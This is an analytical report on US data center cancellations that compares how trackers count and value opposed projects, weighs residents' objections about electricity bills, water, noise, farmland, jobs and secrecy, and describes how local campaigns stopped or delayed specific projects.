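Heatmap thinks its totals are too low because only about 60 percent of data center projects disclose their planned investment. Disclosure is least common early on, when a proposal is also most likely to fail. A speculator may not yet have a tenant to set the budget, and a company negotiating under an NDA has reasons to keep its budget private. If the projects that don't disclose their investment were as large as the others and equally likely to fail, the total would be about $430 billion, but either assumption could be wrong. Amazon has not disclosed the cost of large campuses, while some speculative proposals never had a real budget. Heatmap's totals also leave out some projects stalled by state moratoriums.

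According to the October article, roughly $1 trillion of data center investment now faces sustained or meaningful opposition, and about half of the projects that met a backlash in 2026 were canceled. The cancellation rate was about 40 percent in January, Gizmodo reported. The canceled share is much lower by value. The $260 billion in canceled projects is about a fifth of everything opposed in 2026 if the $1 trillion covers only live projects, and about a quarter if it includes the canceled ones. Either the canceled projects were much smaller than the surviving ones, or the rate of one half leaves out many disputes that are still running. The rise from 40 percent may partly reflect older disputes ending.

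### Delays, stalls and other causes

The two main trackers' counts for 2025 are much closer when only cancellations are included. Vila told Egan that 31 of the 48 projects in 2025 had been canceled and 17 delayed. Heatmap counted at least 25 cancellations that year. A difference of six is small given how much local news each tracker has to search.

The two trackers' counts for the first quarter of 2026 are harder to reconcile. If the same proportion of Data Center Watch's 75 projects had been canceled, it would have counted about 48 cancellations, compared with Heatmap's 20. Delays may have made up more of Data Center Watch's total that quarter, when moratorium proposals were before 14 state legislatures. Data Center Watch may also have found disputes that Heatmap missed, or been quicker to treat a withdrawal as final.

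*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) says that Relae counted a project only if opposition led directly to a denial, a political reversal or a stall. This definition is narrower because it excludes projects that failed for other reasons, such as trouble connecting to the grid. It is also broader because it includes projects that were only stalled, for example by a moratorium or a court order, which make up 14 of the 46. The report's summary nevertheless says that opposition caused the "cancellation" of more than $170 billion in projects, which is the top of a range that starts at $137 billion.

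Industrial Info Resources doesn't separate local opposition from other causes, so its totals can't show how much opponents stopped. It says that some of its 353 projects ran into rising chip prices or shortages of turbines and other equipment, and that a developer may give up when a competitor wins the local contract. The totals indicate that data center projects fail in large numbers, and that a tracker covering only local disputes will find a minority of the failures.

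### Which projects does each tracker find?

Industrial Info Resources also lists the most projects because it follows construction plans of all sizes. Its 353 canceled or postponed projects average about $580 million. Relae counts only data centers that would draw at least 100 MW or that the developer described as serving AI. The 36 projects it could value average between $3.8 billion and $4.8 billion.

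Relae's size threshold probably explains some of the difference in project numbers. Relae counted seven cancellations in the third quarter of 2025, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). Heatmap must have counted at least 11 that quarter, because it found 21 in the second half of the year and more in the third quarter than in the fourth.

Data centers under 100 MW that are missing from Relae's list can't easily explain the gap in dollars for the third quarter of 2026, when Heatmap's total was $66 billion higher. At Epoch AI's cost of $29 billion per gigawatt, a data center just under 100 MW would be worth about $2.9 billion, so Relae would have to be missing at least 23 of them. More likely, Heatmap found some large projects that Relae didn't, or put higher values on the ones they share. Heatmap surveys public officials and regulatory filings as well as local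 media. Relae's researchers searched news coverage, meeting records and other trackers, left out cases without enough public documentation, and don't claim to have found every one.

Sightline's count of nine cancellations is much lower than these numbers. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, suggest that Sightline probably follows large, publicly announced projects rather than every data center under development. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a competing database, and they are scathing about most rivals. But their explanation makes sense, because a little-known company that withdraws a rezoning request may never have announced its project nationally, and such a database would then miss it.

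Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that local opposition commonly stops speculative rezonings but rarely stops projects that already have funding and equipment. Uptime Intelligence found a similar pattern in its short list from early 2026, in which none of the developers had yet invested in physical infrastructure. A tracker that starts from council agendas and neighborhood petitions will therefore count many more cancellations than one that starts from construction schedules, even if both are accurate.

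The trackers aren't fully independent either. Gutierrez names Data Center Watch as a source for Relae's list. Gutierrez also reports that cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in early 2026, and cites Heatmap for the increase. Those numbers add up to more than 50, so they can't describe Relae's 46 projects. Uptime Intelligence also takes its history from Heatmap, so the rise from six to 25 in all three sources comes from one count.

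### The same project at different prices

Data Center Watch gave no value for Amazon's campus in Warrenton, Virginia, while Relae valued it at $39 million, the price of the land. A third tracker could reasonably estimate its value in the billions.

Trackers' totals can also differ widely for a whole state. In April 2026, Egan reported that Industrial Info Resources had counted 32 canceled or postponed projects in Virginia, worth $13.8 billion. Data Center Watch's first report valued the Prince William campus alone at $24.7 billion. Industrial Info Resources must have valued the campus at much less, not counted it as canceled or postponed, or placed its construction outside the period covered.

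Relae had usable dollar values for only 36 of its 46 projects. Some came from developers, some were midpoints of a range, and others were estimates based on a project's size. Only 15 projects had disclosed figures for planned power use, which total about 8.2 GW. Like Data Center Watch, Relae counts Tract's withdrawn Arizona project at its full $14 billion.

Some discrepancies are just mistakes. Johnson gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million. It must be $271 billion, since Relae had already counted at least $137 billion by mid-May 2026 and added $64 billion in the third quarter. The July article from Industrial Info Resources gives 353 projects worth $205 billion in its main text, but 351 worth $250 billion in a summary box. (The $64 billion in Relae's third-quarter figure isn't a mistake, although it happens to match Data Center Watch's first total from 2025.)

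### When does a project count as stopped?

A data center proposal can be blocked more than once. In San Marcos, Texas, the planning commission rejected a $1.5 billion project in March 2025, and a city council vote that August fell short of the required supermajority. The developer returned with stricter promises on water use, but the council rejected the project in February 2026. One tracker could reasonably count the project in the third quarter of 2025 and another in the first quarter of 2026. A tracker that counts disruptions quarter by quarter might include it in both.

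Timing could also explain why the trackers disagree about which part of 2025 was busiest. Data Center Watch appears to have counted the most projects in the spring quarter, with 20, followed by 28 over the next six months. Heatmap found only four cancellations in the first half of the year and 21 in the second. A project delayed in May and cancelled in September would appear as a delay in Data Center Watch's second-quarter count and as a cancellation in Heatmap's third-quarter count. Vila's breakdown of the year supports this. If 31 of the 48 projects had ended and only 28 date from the second half, at least three of the spring's 20 must have ended, and probably more. Data Center Watch's totals since late March 2025 add up to roughly $350 billion, but that sum may count such projects twice.

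Industrial Info Resources groups projects by when construction was supposed to begin, not by when they were canceled or delayed. Its April count of 186 covered projects due to start between 2025 and 2027, while its July count of 353 covered those due to start between 2026 and 2030, so the longer window explains part of the increase. A better comparison is between April's count and the 112 canceled or delayed projects that Egan reported in December 2025, apparently for the same window. The count rose by about two-thirds in those four months.

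### Which trends do the trackers share?

Every tracker whose figures allow a rough comparison shows more projects in trouble in 2026 than in 2025. Data Center Watch recorded 120 blocked or delayed projects in the first half of 2026, two and a half times its total for the previous year, though some may be counted in both quarters. Relae's count for the third quarter rose from seven to 16. In Heatmap's new series, the projects canceled in three months were worth more than those canceled in all of 2025. Industrial Info Resources also recorded an increase. It doesn't select projects by whether they are disputed, so more press attention to protests can't explain the increase, but its figures don't show that protests caused it.

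Virginia and Indiana also appear near the top of most lists. Of Relae's 46 projects, 11 are in Virginia and seven are in Indiana. Industrial Info Resources' April count has 32 and 18, respectively. Both states have attracted many proposals. The count for Texas varies more by tracker. Heatmap found no cancellations there in 2025, whereas Relae had five canceled or stalled projects between January 2024 and May 2026.

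Only Relae's data show a shift from developers withdrawing projects to local governments rejecting them. Up to May 2026, developer withdrawals were about twice as common as denials and zoning bans combined. In the third quarter of 2026, local governments blocked 11 of the 16 canceled projects, seven through denials and four through bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Sixteen projects are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, more officials are willing to refuse a data center outright.

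It is less clear whether opposition was still stopping more projects each quarter by late 2026. Data Center Watch's numbers fell in the second quarter, but Heatmap's dollar total was high in the third. Both could be right, because they cover different months and only Data Center Watch includes delays. A third-quarter count from Data Center Watch would help settle the question, but the group appears not to have published one by early December. Its second-quarter report came out in late September, almost three months after the quarter ended.

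## What do residents object to, and how well founded are the objections?

Residents complain most about water. Gizmodo reported that opponents raised it in more than 40 percent of the contested projects Heatmap Pro reviewed, and that energy use and higher electricity prices came next. CRE Daily's report on the same review also lists noise as a frequent complaint, and Data Center Watch lists property values and the loss of green space.

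The most common objections aren't always the best supported. Residents are right almost everywhere that officials negotiate in secret and that a finished data center employs few people. Higher electricity bills are a problem in regions short of power plants, but not everywhere. Whether water, noise and air pollution are problems depends mainly on the site and the equipment. The evidence is weakest for the claims that data centers cause a national loss of farmland and lower home values.

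### What people say on Reddit

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, studied 798 Reddit posts and 102,328 comments from more than a decade to find out why people oppose data centers. Two reviewers with engineering backgrounds labeled 300 of the posts as supporting data centers, opposing them or neither. Four open AI models labeled the same 300 posts, and the researchers then used DeepSeek v3.1, whose labels best matched the reviewers', to label all 798. It classed 246 posts as opposing, 96 as supporting and 456 as neither. The opposing posts drew 43,946 comments, about 8.5 times as many as the supporting ones.

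The model also wrote a sentence or two explaining each label, and software grouped similar explanations together. The opposing posts fell into four clusters.

| Cluster | Share of opposing posts | Typical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Resource consumption and scarcity | 43% | Data centers take water and electricity that residents need |
| Community resistance and secrecy | 34% | Officials and developers can't be trusted, and the approval process is hidden or unfair |
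| Political opposition | 13% | Government should pause construction |
| Political and corporate accountability | 8% | Companies benefit while residents pay |

The 43 percent and Heatmap's figure for water measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. Heatmap could record several complaints about one project, while each Reddit post went into a single cluster, and the cluster behind the 43 percent combines water with electricity. The labeling rules also required the model to count any worry about water, electricity, cost or health as opposition, so complaints about resources were bound to be common.

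The secrecy cluster is mixed too. Its most characteristic words include "power" and "electricity" as well as "planning" and "tax", and one of its representative posts is about New Brunswick, in Canada. Reddit users also aren't a fair sample of the people who live near proposed sites.

But Gutierrez came to a similar view of secrecy from project records. In the disputes that Relae studied, nondisclosure agreements, unnamed end users and closed-door talks came up in opponents' arguments more consistently than any other concern. This is compatible with water being the most common complaint, since a resident may come to a hearing to ask about water and leave angrier that nobody would answer.

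### Electricity bills

Whether a data center raises other people's rates depends on how much it costs to serve and who pays. A utility's rates have to cover the cost of power plants or purchased power, long-distance transmission lines and local wires. Where state regulators set rates, they approve the total a utility can collect each year and divide it among households, businesses and industry, usually by each group's share of peak demand, energy use and customers. In much of the country, utilities and retailers also buy power on a wholesale market, where one large new buyer can raise the price for everybody.

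A new customer lowers average rates if the added cost of serving it, per kilowatt-hour, is below the system's average cost, and raises them if it is above, according to EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026). EPRI is a research institute that utilities largely fund.

A hypothetical utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year at a total cost of $1.5 billion, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center draws a steady 228 MW, or 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which takes $120 million in fuel to generate. If the utility has spare capacity, it only needs a substation and some line work, at $60 million a year. The added cost is then $180 million, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it has to build a power plant and transmission lines, at $260 million a year, the added cost is $380 million, or 19 cents per kilowatt-hour.

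The rate for everyone else then depends on what the data center pays.

| What the data center pays | Others' rate if the utility has spare capacity | Others' rate if the utility has to build |
|---|---|---|
| The same average rate as everyone else | 14.0 cents | 15.7 cents |
| A discounted rate of 10 cents | 14.8 cents | 16.8 cents |
| Exactly the cost it adds | 15.0 cents | 15.0 cents |
| Nothing, because it never opens after the utility has built for it | 15.6 cents | 17.6 cents |

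For a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, each cent is worth $100. The most expensive outcome is a project that the utility builds for and that then never opens, because the other customers have to pay for the plant and the lines by themselves. Utilities can protect them with deposits and minimum payments. (Without that protection, residents who defeat a project late could end up paying for its power plant.)

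#### What happened up to 2024

For most of the past decade, the United States looked more like the spare-capacity case. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that each 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4 percent. Between 2019 and 2024, that added up to 6 percent for the average customer. Rates in Virginia, which has the most data centers, rose about as much as in the average state.

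A plain comparison of states would be misleading, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers needed a factor that attracted data centers but didn't itself affect electricity prices, so they used the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. This is ingenious, but highways also attract factories and warehouses, which could affect rates too. The link between highways and data centers is also a little weak statistically, although a test designed for weak links still ruled out a price increase. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI. The direction of their result is more believable than the exact 6 percent.

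Watten and colleagues warn that a shortage of supply could reverse the effect, and their data stop in 2024. In 2025, residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, after roughly tracking it since 2019, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026).

#### PJM and Texas

The clearest evidence of harm comes from PJM, the wholesale electricity market that covers Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and an auction sets the price per megawatt per day. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), that price rose from $28.92 for the year starting in mid-2024 to $269.92 for the next. It was $325.00 in the latest auction, for 2028–29, and would have been higher without a temporary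 cap.

PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, Utility Dive reported. He puts their share of the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46 percent. About 67 million people live in PJM's territory, so $6.3 billion would be roughly $94 each for the year if they paid all of it, but businesses and the data centers themselves pay part. Some of the cost is for data centers that PJM expects but that haven't been built, so households may be paying for projects that a county board will reject.

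Texas has a different market. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen there if developers built all 371 announced projects, totaling 38.9 GW, by 2030. In the main case, household costs from May to October rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission lines. If the data centers pay no share of the transmission charge, the increase is 1.87 cents.

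Developers won't build all 371, but with only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for the full amount.

#### The industry's reply

Companies say they cover the full cost of their electricity service. E3 (2025), a consultancy working for Amazon, compared what Amazon's data centers paid with the cost of serving them and found that other customers were not subsidizing them. JLARC, Virginia's legislative auditor, also concluded in 2024 that data centers were covering their cost of service. But it estimated that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion Energy household's bill by 2040.

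Both findings can be right, because a data center can cover every cost that its utility assigns to it and still raise the auction price that everyone in PJM pays. E3's comparison is good evidence against the claim that Amazon gets a discount at its neighbors' expense, but it provides little evidence about the wholesale market.

Rivera Rivota and colleagues, whose paper had support from Google's charitable arm, point to other causes of rising bills, including storms, wildfires, gas prices and the replacement of old equipment. They also note that electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, fell in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada between 2019 and 2025. All three are among the 15 states where data centers use the most power, so large numbers of data centers don't always bring higher rates.

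Some of the figures in circulation are also wrong. Gizmodo wrote that people living near data centers had seen their electricity bills jump 267 percent in five years. The number comes from a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices, which are only part of a household bill, and it applies to the worst-affected places.

The objection is therefore sound in PJM, plausible in Texas and weak as a claim about the whole country. The effect on bills is also regional. If a Virginia county rejects a data center and the developer builds it in Ohio, the project still draws on PJM's supply, so the Virginians' bills may hardly change.

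### Water

A data center's servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Many facilities remove this heat by evaporating water, and most fuel-burning and nuclear power plants also need cooling water. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes Harvard research that treats these two uses of water as separate problems. The local water supply has to cover on-site cooling, while the power plant may be in another river basin.

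Nationally, the power plants that supply data centers consume far more water than the data centers themselves. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites a federal laboratory's estimate that data centers consumed 17.4 billion gallons on site in 2023, while generating their electricity consumed 211 billion. Together these made up less than 1 percent of US water consumption. In Texas, the Bureau of Economic Geology at the University of Texas estimated that the two uses totaled 25 billion gallons in 2025, about 0.4 percent of the state's water use.

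These percentages are reassuring about the country as a whole, but readers can learn almost nothing from them about a particular town. The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, has had Google data centers since 2006. They used 12 percent of the city's water in 2012 and a third in 2024, according to OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026). In 2025 they used 550 million gallons, or about 40 percent, according to Daily Tidings' *Google Data Centers Used 40% of The Dalles’ Water*. That is about 1.5 million gallons a day, or half a million for each of Google's three sites.

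Hillsboro, also in Oregon, has far more data centers, but they use only a small share of the city's water. The city estimates that about 14 sites used 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76 percent of the total. The average site used about 22,000 gallons a day, less than a twentieth of the average at Google's sites in The Dalles. Google's sites are probably larger and rely more on evaporative cooling.

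#### Is a data center like an office building?

JLARC found that most data centers in Virginia used no more water than a large office building, a comparison that industry groups favor and have repeated in other states. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, tested the comparison with figures for 65 facilities worldwide, mostly from company reports. The median facility withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, nearly seven times the 18,000 gallons for a large office building, and 91 percent of the facilities withdrew more than the office building. The three largest users averaged 3.1 million gallons a day.

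Their comparison is imperfect because some of the 65 "facilities" may be whole campuses, a poor match for a single office building, and the office data are from 2012. The average site in Hillsboro, at 22,000 gallons, would fit the industry's claim well. So the claim can be true of an ordinary data center in Virginia or Oregon but badly wrong for a large campus run by Google or Microsoft. The biggest disputes are about large campuses, so residents are right to want a water-use figure for the proposed project before accepting the claim.

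Annual totals also hide two differences that matter to a water utility:

- Demand on the hottest day can be 3 to 30 times a data center's average. For a hospital the ratio is usually below 3. Pipes, pumps and treatment plants have to be big enough for that one day, even if they stand half idle for the rest of the year.
- A typical data center consumes 74 percent of the water it withdraws, mostly through evaporation. For US public water supplies as a whole the figure is about 12 percent, and the rest goes back to rivers and aquifers where others can use it.

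Hillsboro can meet demand on a hot day because it can treat 41.7 million gallons and its customers need about 30 million at the peak. A smaller system might have to expand to serve a single customer.

#### Can developers fix it?

Developers can avoid much of the local water use by choosing different cooling equipment. Closed-loop systems recirculate the same water, and air cooling needs very little. But both generally use more electricity than evaporative cooling, so switching can move some of the water use to a power plant and increase the load on the grid, which may then need more power lines. The switch is sensible in a dry town with a good electricity supply.

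Companies also pay for new supplies. In The Dalles, Google spent $28 million on improvements, including a system that stores treated water underground, Columbia Gorge News reported. The system and water rights that Google donated should together give the city another 100 million gallons a year. An official said this is more than the new data centers will need. Google's annual use had already grown by about 195 million gallons between 2021 and 2025.

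The city also wants federal land in Mount Hood National Forest to enlarge its reservoir. Opponents fear that the water would go to Google, according to the Sierra Club's *Data Centers Are Hogging This Town’s Water*. The mayor told OPB that the city had planned the expansion without Google. But Daily Tidings reports that the city's water plan puts business demand at 5.7 million gallons a day by 2034. The whole city used less than 4 million gallons a day in 2025, based on Google's 1.5 million gallons being 40 percent of the total. Google may not have prompted the plan, but business demand on that scale seems unlikely without it.

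Water bills are less of a concern than electricity bills, at least in Hillsboro. The City of Hillsboro says industrial customers pay $5.17 per 748 gallons, while most households pay $3.99 or $4.58. It says it reviews the rates every five or six years so that each group pays for what it uses.

The worry about water is well founded where a large campus would use evaporative cooling and draw on a small or dry supply. This isn't rare. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of the data centers built or planned since 2022 were in places with high water stress. But water is a poor reason to oppose a data center with closed-loop cooling in a city that has plenty of it.

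### Noise and air pollution

Fans and chillers run day and night, and many make a low hum that carries farther and passes through walls more easily than a high-pitched sound. JLARC found that the noise near Virginia data centers generally wasn't loud enough to damage hearing, but that residents near some of them said the constant noise affected their well-being. About a third of the state's data centers were near homes.

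Noise from a data center can bother neighbors without breaking the law. Many noise ordinances were written with parties and machinery in mind, and the usual decibel scale gives little weight to low frequencies. JLARC recommended letting local governments require a sound study before approving a data center and set limits on low-frequency noise.

Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A house 1,000 feet away therefore gets about 12 decibels less than one at 250 feet, which most people would hear as less than half as loud. Developers can also fit quieter fans and build sound walls. The noise objection is therefore strong at some sites and negligible at others, and a study done before the vote can usually show which.

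How much a data center pollutes the air depends on whether its generators are for emergencies or for everyday power. Most data centers keep diesel generators for blackouts and run them only during tests and outages. These generators emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. JLARC found that they contributed at most a few percent of the nitrogen oxides in Northern Virginia, even though the region has the largest concentration of data centers in the world.

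Some developers generate their own electricity with gas turbines to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. The turbines run for much of the day, so the neighbors live beside a power plant, and their objection has a solid basis. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial images of 35 turbines at the data center of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. The county later approved a permit for 15. Data Center Watch expected projects with their own power supply to attract additional opposition.

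The objection to gas plants near data centers also conflicts with the objection about bills. When Zhou and colleagues allowed new gas plants next to the Texas data centers in their model, the increase in household costs fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, because less power had to travel over crowded lines. The model put gas plants at 44 of the 51 places where data centers would connect to the grid. Costs would rise less for households across the state, but the people near those 44 places would get most of the exhaust and noise.

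Other evidence on air pollution is weaker. Gizmodo cites a study by the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, which found that people within a mile of data centers regulated by the Environmental Protection Agency breathed dirtier air than the national average. Most existing data centers are in urban areas, where traffic and industry also pollute the air, so this doesn't show that the data centers were the cause. A projection cited by Fortune puts the environmental and public health costs of AI's growth at $25 billion a year, but a national total doesn't show how polluted the air would be near a particular site.

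### Farmland and home values

Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Pew Research Center finding that 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas, while more than two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. A campus can cover several hundred acres, and farmland built over with concrete and substations is unlikely to be farmed again.

The loss of farmland to data centers is a negligible threat to the nation's food supply. If every one of the 3,146 projects in Industrial Info Resources' pipeline took 300 acres of farmland, they would use about 940,000 acres, or roughly 0.1 percent of the 880 million acres of US farmland. That estimate is high because many of the projects won't be built and many others won't be on farms.

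The local objection is more reasonable. The broker Curt Holcomb puts land with power and water at $25 a square foot, or more than $1 million an acre, a price no crop can justify. The owner may be delighted to sell, but a farmer who rents the field loses it, and the neighbors lose the view and perhaps the rural character that made them move there. These losses are real, but measurement can't settle whether they outweigh the gains, because that depends on what kind of place people want the county to be.

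There is little evidence on how data centers affect home values. Noise or a view of a blank 80-foot wall could make a house harder to sell. But a county with a large new source of revenue can lower its property taxes or improve its schools, and either would make houses there more attractive. Land prices could also rise because another data center developer might want to buy. The houses right next to a noisy site are the most likely to lose value, and an average for the whole county could easily hide their losses. A useful study would therefore compare sales of similar homes near a site and farther away, before and after the announcement. Until there are more such studies from several parts of the country, it is too early to say confidently whether data centers raise or lower home values.

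### Few jobs and large tax breaks

A data center needs few workers once it is built. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 full-time workers, around half of them contractors. Construction employs many more, up to about 1,500 at the peak, but each building takes only a year to a year and a half to build.

The industry responds by citing larger job totals. JLARC credited data centers with about 74,000 jobs across Virginia's economy, including those at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. Most of these jobs depended on construction, so they last only as long as companies keep building. Building has continued for many years in Northern Virginia, but in a rural county with one campus, most of the workers would leave when it was finished.

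The complaint about few permanent jobs is well supported. Employment is the weakest argument developers can make for a project, and tax revenue is the best. Loudoun County, Virginia, expected nearly $900 million in tax revenue from data centers in fiscal 2025, or about $2,000 per resident. JLARC had earlier found that data centers provided 31 percent of the county's revenue. The county taxes their computer equipment every year, and companies keep replacing old servers with expensive new ones. Data centers also bring few schoolchildren and little traffic, so the county spends little on services for them.

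But Loudoun is an exception. In the five Virginia localities with the most established data center industries, data centers' share of local revenue ranged from 31 percent to less than 1 percent. How much a county gains depends on the number of data centers, the tax rate on equipment and what the county agrees to give up.

Counties in Virginia can still collect property tax from data centers that are exempt from the state's sales tax, and this income made Loudoun County rich. A local abatement like the one in New Albany, Ohio, gives up that kind of income. Google's tax breaks in The Dalles, Oregon, are worth up to $260 million, according to ITPro's *Google data centre soaks up a third of Oregon city's water supply*.

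A tax break can still be worthwhile if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because collecting part of a large tax bill is better than collecting nothing. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the company would have left, and the company has an incentive to say so. Utilities are quoting waits of several years for power, so a county with a good electricity supply may be able to offer a much smaller tax break than it thinks. The objection is strongest against long abatements of local property tax and weak against a data center that pays the full rate.

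### Secret negotiations

Secrecy makes the other objections harder to settle. Residents can't judge whether their worries about water or bills are justified if they don't know how a data center will be cooled, who will use it or what the terms of its tax deal are. Industrial Info Resources lists closed-door talks over tax breaks among the main complaints, and the nondisclosure agreements that Bonds found in Virginia suggest such secrecy is common.

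The city of The Dalles fought a newspaper's request for Google's water records for 13 months, ITPro reports, and Google paid the city's legal fees, according to Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?*. The records, once released, showed that Google used about 355 million gallons in 2021. The city signed its agreement for two more Google data centers that same year, before residents knew how much water the existing ones used.

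Companies have good reason for some secrecy early on, since a landowner who learns that Google is the buyer will ask for more money. But that doesn't justify a city hiding how much public water a customer uses. Fortune noted that many other technology companies routinely share these figures.

A nondisclosure agreement doesn't prove that a project would do harm. Hillsboro's data centers, for example, would use the same small share of the city's water whether or not the city published the figure. Koyama and colleagues suggest publishing tax agreements before the final vote and limiting confidentiality on terms that affect local water, power and taxes. Residents could then check a developer's claims before the council decided, and a developer whose claims were true would lose little.

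## How do local campaigns stop or delay a project?

A local campaign has to persuade or force someone who can stop the project, such as a county board, a judge or the developer. Pressure on elected officials can be enough before a rezoning vote, but once the rezoning is approved, opponents usually have to replace those officials or find a legal mistake in the approval. The table gives an example of each route, along with Saline Township, Michigan, where construction went ahead after the local board had said no.

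| Place and developer | Route | Who made the key decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona (Tract) | Pressure before a rezoning vote | The developer | Withdrawn in spring 2024; larger campus planned nearby |
| Peculiar, Missouri (Diode Ventures) | Change to the zoning code | The city's aldermen | Data centers removed from the code in October 2024 |
| Cascade Locks, Oregon (Roundhouse) | Recall election | Voters, then the port authority | Canceled in July 2023 |
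| Warrenton, Virginia (Amazon) | Council elections and lawsuits | Voters and a court | On hold under a court order in March 2025 |
| Prince William County, Virginia (QTS and Compass) | Lawsuits | State courts | Abandoned in July 2026 |
| Minnesota and South Dakota | Loss of tax breaks | State lawmakers | Major projects suspended by mid-2025 |
| Birmingham, Alabama | Moratorium | The city council | New applications paused in March 2026; two existing projects spared |
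| Saline Township, Michigan (Related Digital) | Refusal to rezone | The township board, which then settled a lawsuit | Under construction since November 2025 |

### Pressure before a rezoning vote

Campaigns often start with little time. Miklian found 15 counties where local reporters had given the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting about a data center, and the median notice was 12 days. Residents still attended or spoke in 11 of those counties.

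In Arizona, opponents got a rezoning request withdrawn before it had a hearing. In November 2023, Tract asked Maricopa County to rezone about 1,000 acres west of Phoenix for a data center campus, according to ABC15's *$14 billion West Valley data center project request withdrawn*. The land lay outside any city, between Goodyear and Buckeye, so the county would decide, but both cities objected. Their staff said the campus was incompatible with the housing planned for the land, and residents started a petition.

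Tract tried to compromise by lowering the maximum building height from 110 feet to 60 and widening the setbacks from 100 feet to 500, according to AZBEX, an Arizona construction news service. The changes didn't persuade the cities, and Tract withdrew all four applications in spring 2024. Its chief executive, Grant van Rooyen, told Data Center Dynamics that the company was moving ahead with other sites around Phoenix instead.

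Tract announced a bigger replacement in August 2024. It had bought 2,069 acres in Buckeye for $136 million and planned up to 40 data centers and $20 billion of investment, according to AZ Big Media. The city had once approved nearly 10,000 homes there, but its council had since opened the land to data centers. Tract and the city agreed to cap the campus's water use at 2,000 acre-feet a year, less than half of what the homes would have needed, InBuckeye reported. The cap is still about 650 million gallons, more than Google used in The Dalles in 2025. Residents petitioned against this site too, but this time the city made the decision, and it wanted the project. The first campaign had kept a campus away from existing neighborhoods, as many of its supporters wanted.

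It isn't always clear whether local pressure caused a withdrawal. In early 2026, Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a 250 MW campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions. But *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company cited zoning changes that had pushed back construction.

Opponents can also get a project scaled down. In May 2026, the developer of La Osa, a $33 billion proposal in Pinal County, Arizona, cut its plan from 59 data center buildings to 11 after a backlash from residents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Data center developer cuts 80% of massive Arizona project after backlash* (2026). A tracker that counts only cancellations would leave out this 48-building reduction.

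### Changing the zoning code

Peculiar, a small city in Missouri, stopped a $1.5 billion data center project by changing its zoning rules. The city had earlier allowed data centers in its light industrial district, and Diode Ventures then planned up to seven buildings near a new substation, according to Data Center Dynamics. Residents formed a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar.

In August 2024, before a standing-room crowd of 60, Peculiar's Board of Aldermen voted unanimously for a 100-day moratorium on data centers. Bassett (2024) reports in *Peculiar places 100-day moratorium on data centers* that the aldermen wanted time for research and perhaps for changes to the code. During the moratorium, the city would not accept or review plans under the old rules.

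The planning commission split 3–3 in October on whether to remove data centers from the district, so it sent the aldermen no recommendation. Bassett reported in *Peculiar unanimously kills data center* that 13 residents spoke against the project at the aldermen's hearing, and that the board then voted unanimously to remove data centers. One alderman, Robert Wells, told KSHB television reporter Ledonne that city staff had misled the board by comparing data centers to computer equipment manufacturing.

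A code change is powerful because it applies to every future applicant. It has to take effect before a project gets its permit, though, because a permit generally gives the developer rights under the rules in force when the government issues it. A complete ban is also legally risky in states where a local government can't entirely exclude a legitimate land use, a risk Saline Township later faced.

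Until January 2026, developers could put a data center in nearly any part of Kansas City, Missouri. The city council then voted unanimously to limit the locations and require an approval process, according to KCUR's *Kansas City just changed its zoning to make data centers harder* (2026). The change gave opponents a chance to fight each project, but no assurance of winning.

### Removing officials

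Cascade Locks, Oregon, had the quickest result. In June 2023, voters recalled two port authority officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project a month later. Data Center Watch reports that residents had worried about higher utility rates and doubted the developer's credibility.

Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, also removed council members who had supported an Amazon data center, but this didn't immediately end the project. More than 500 people came to a town council meeting in 2023, and nearly 130 of them spoke against it, including the actor Robert Duvall. The council backed the project anyway, and town staff approved the site plan in April 2024, with 27 conditions. By the end of that year's November election, every council member who had supported the project and run again had lost.

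Every member of the new council opposed the project, but the approvals remained valid after the officials who granted them left office. As of March 2025, a court order was delaying the project by at least a year. The order came from one of three lawsuits by Citizens for Fauquier County, a local civic group that was challenging the project's special permit and seeking emails the town had withheld.

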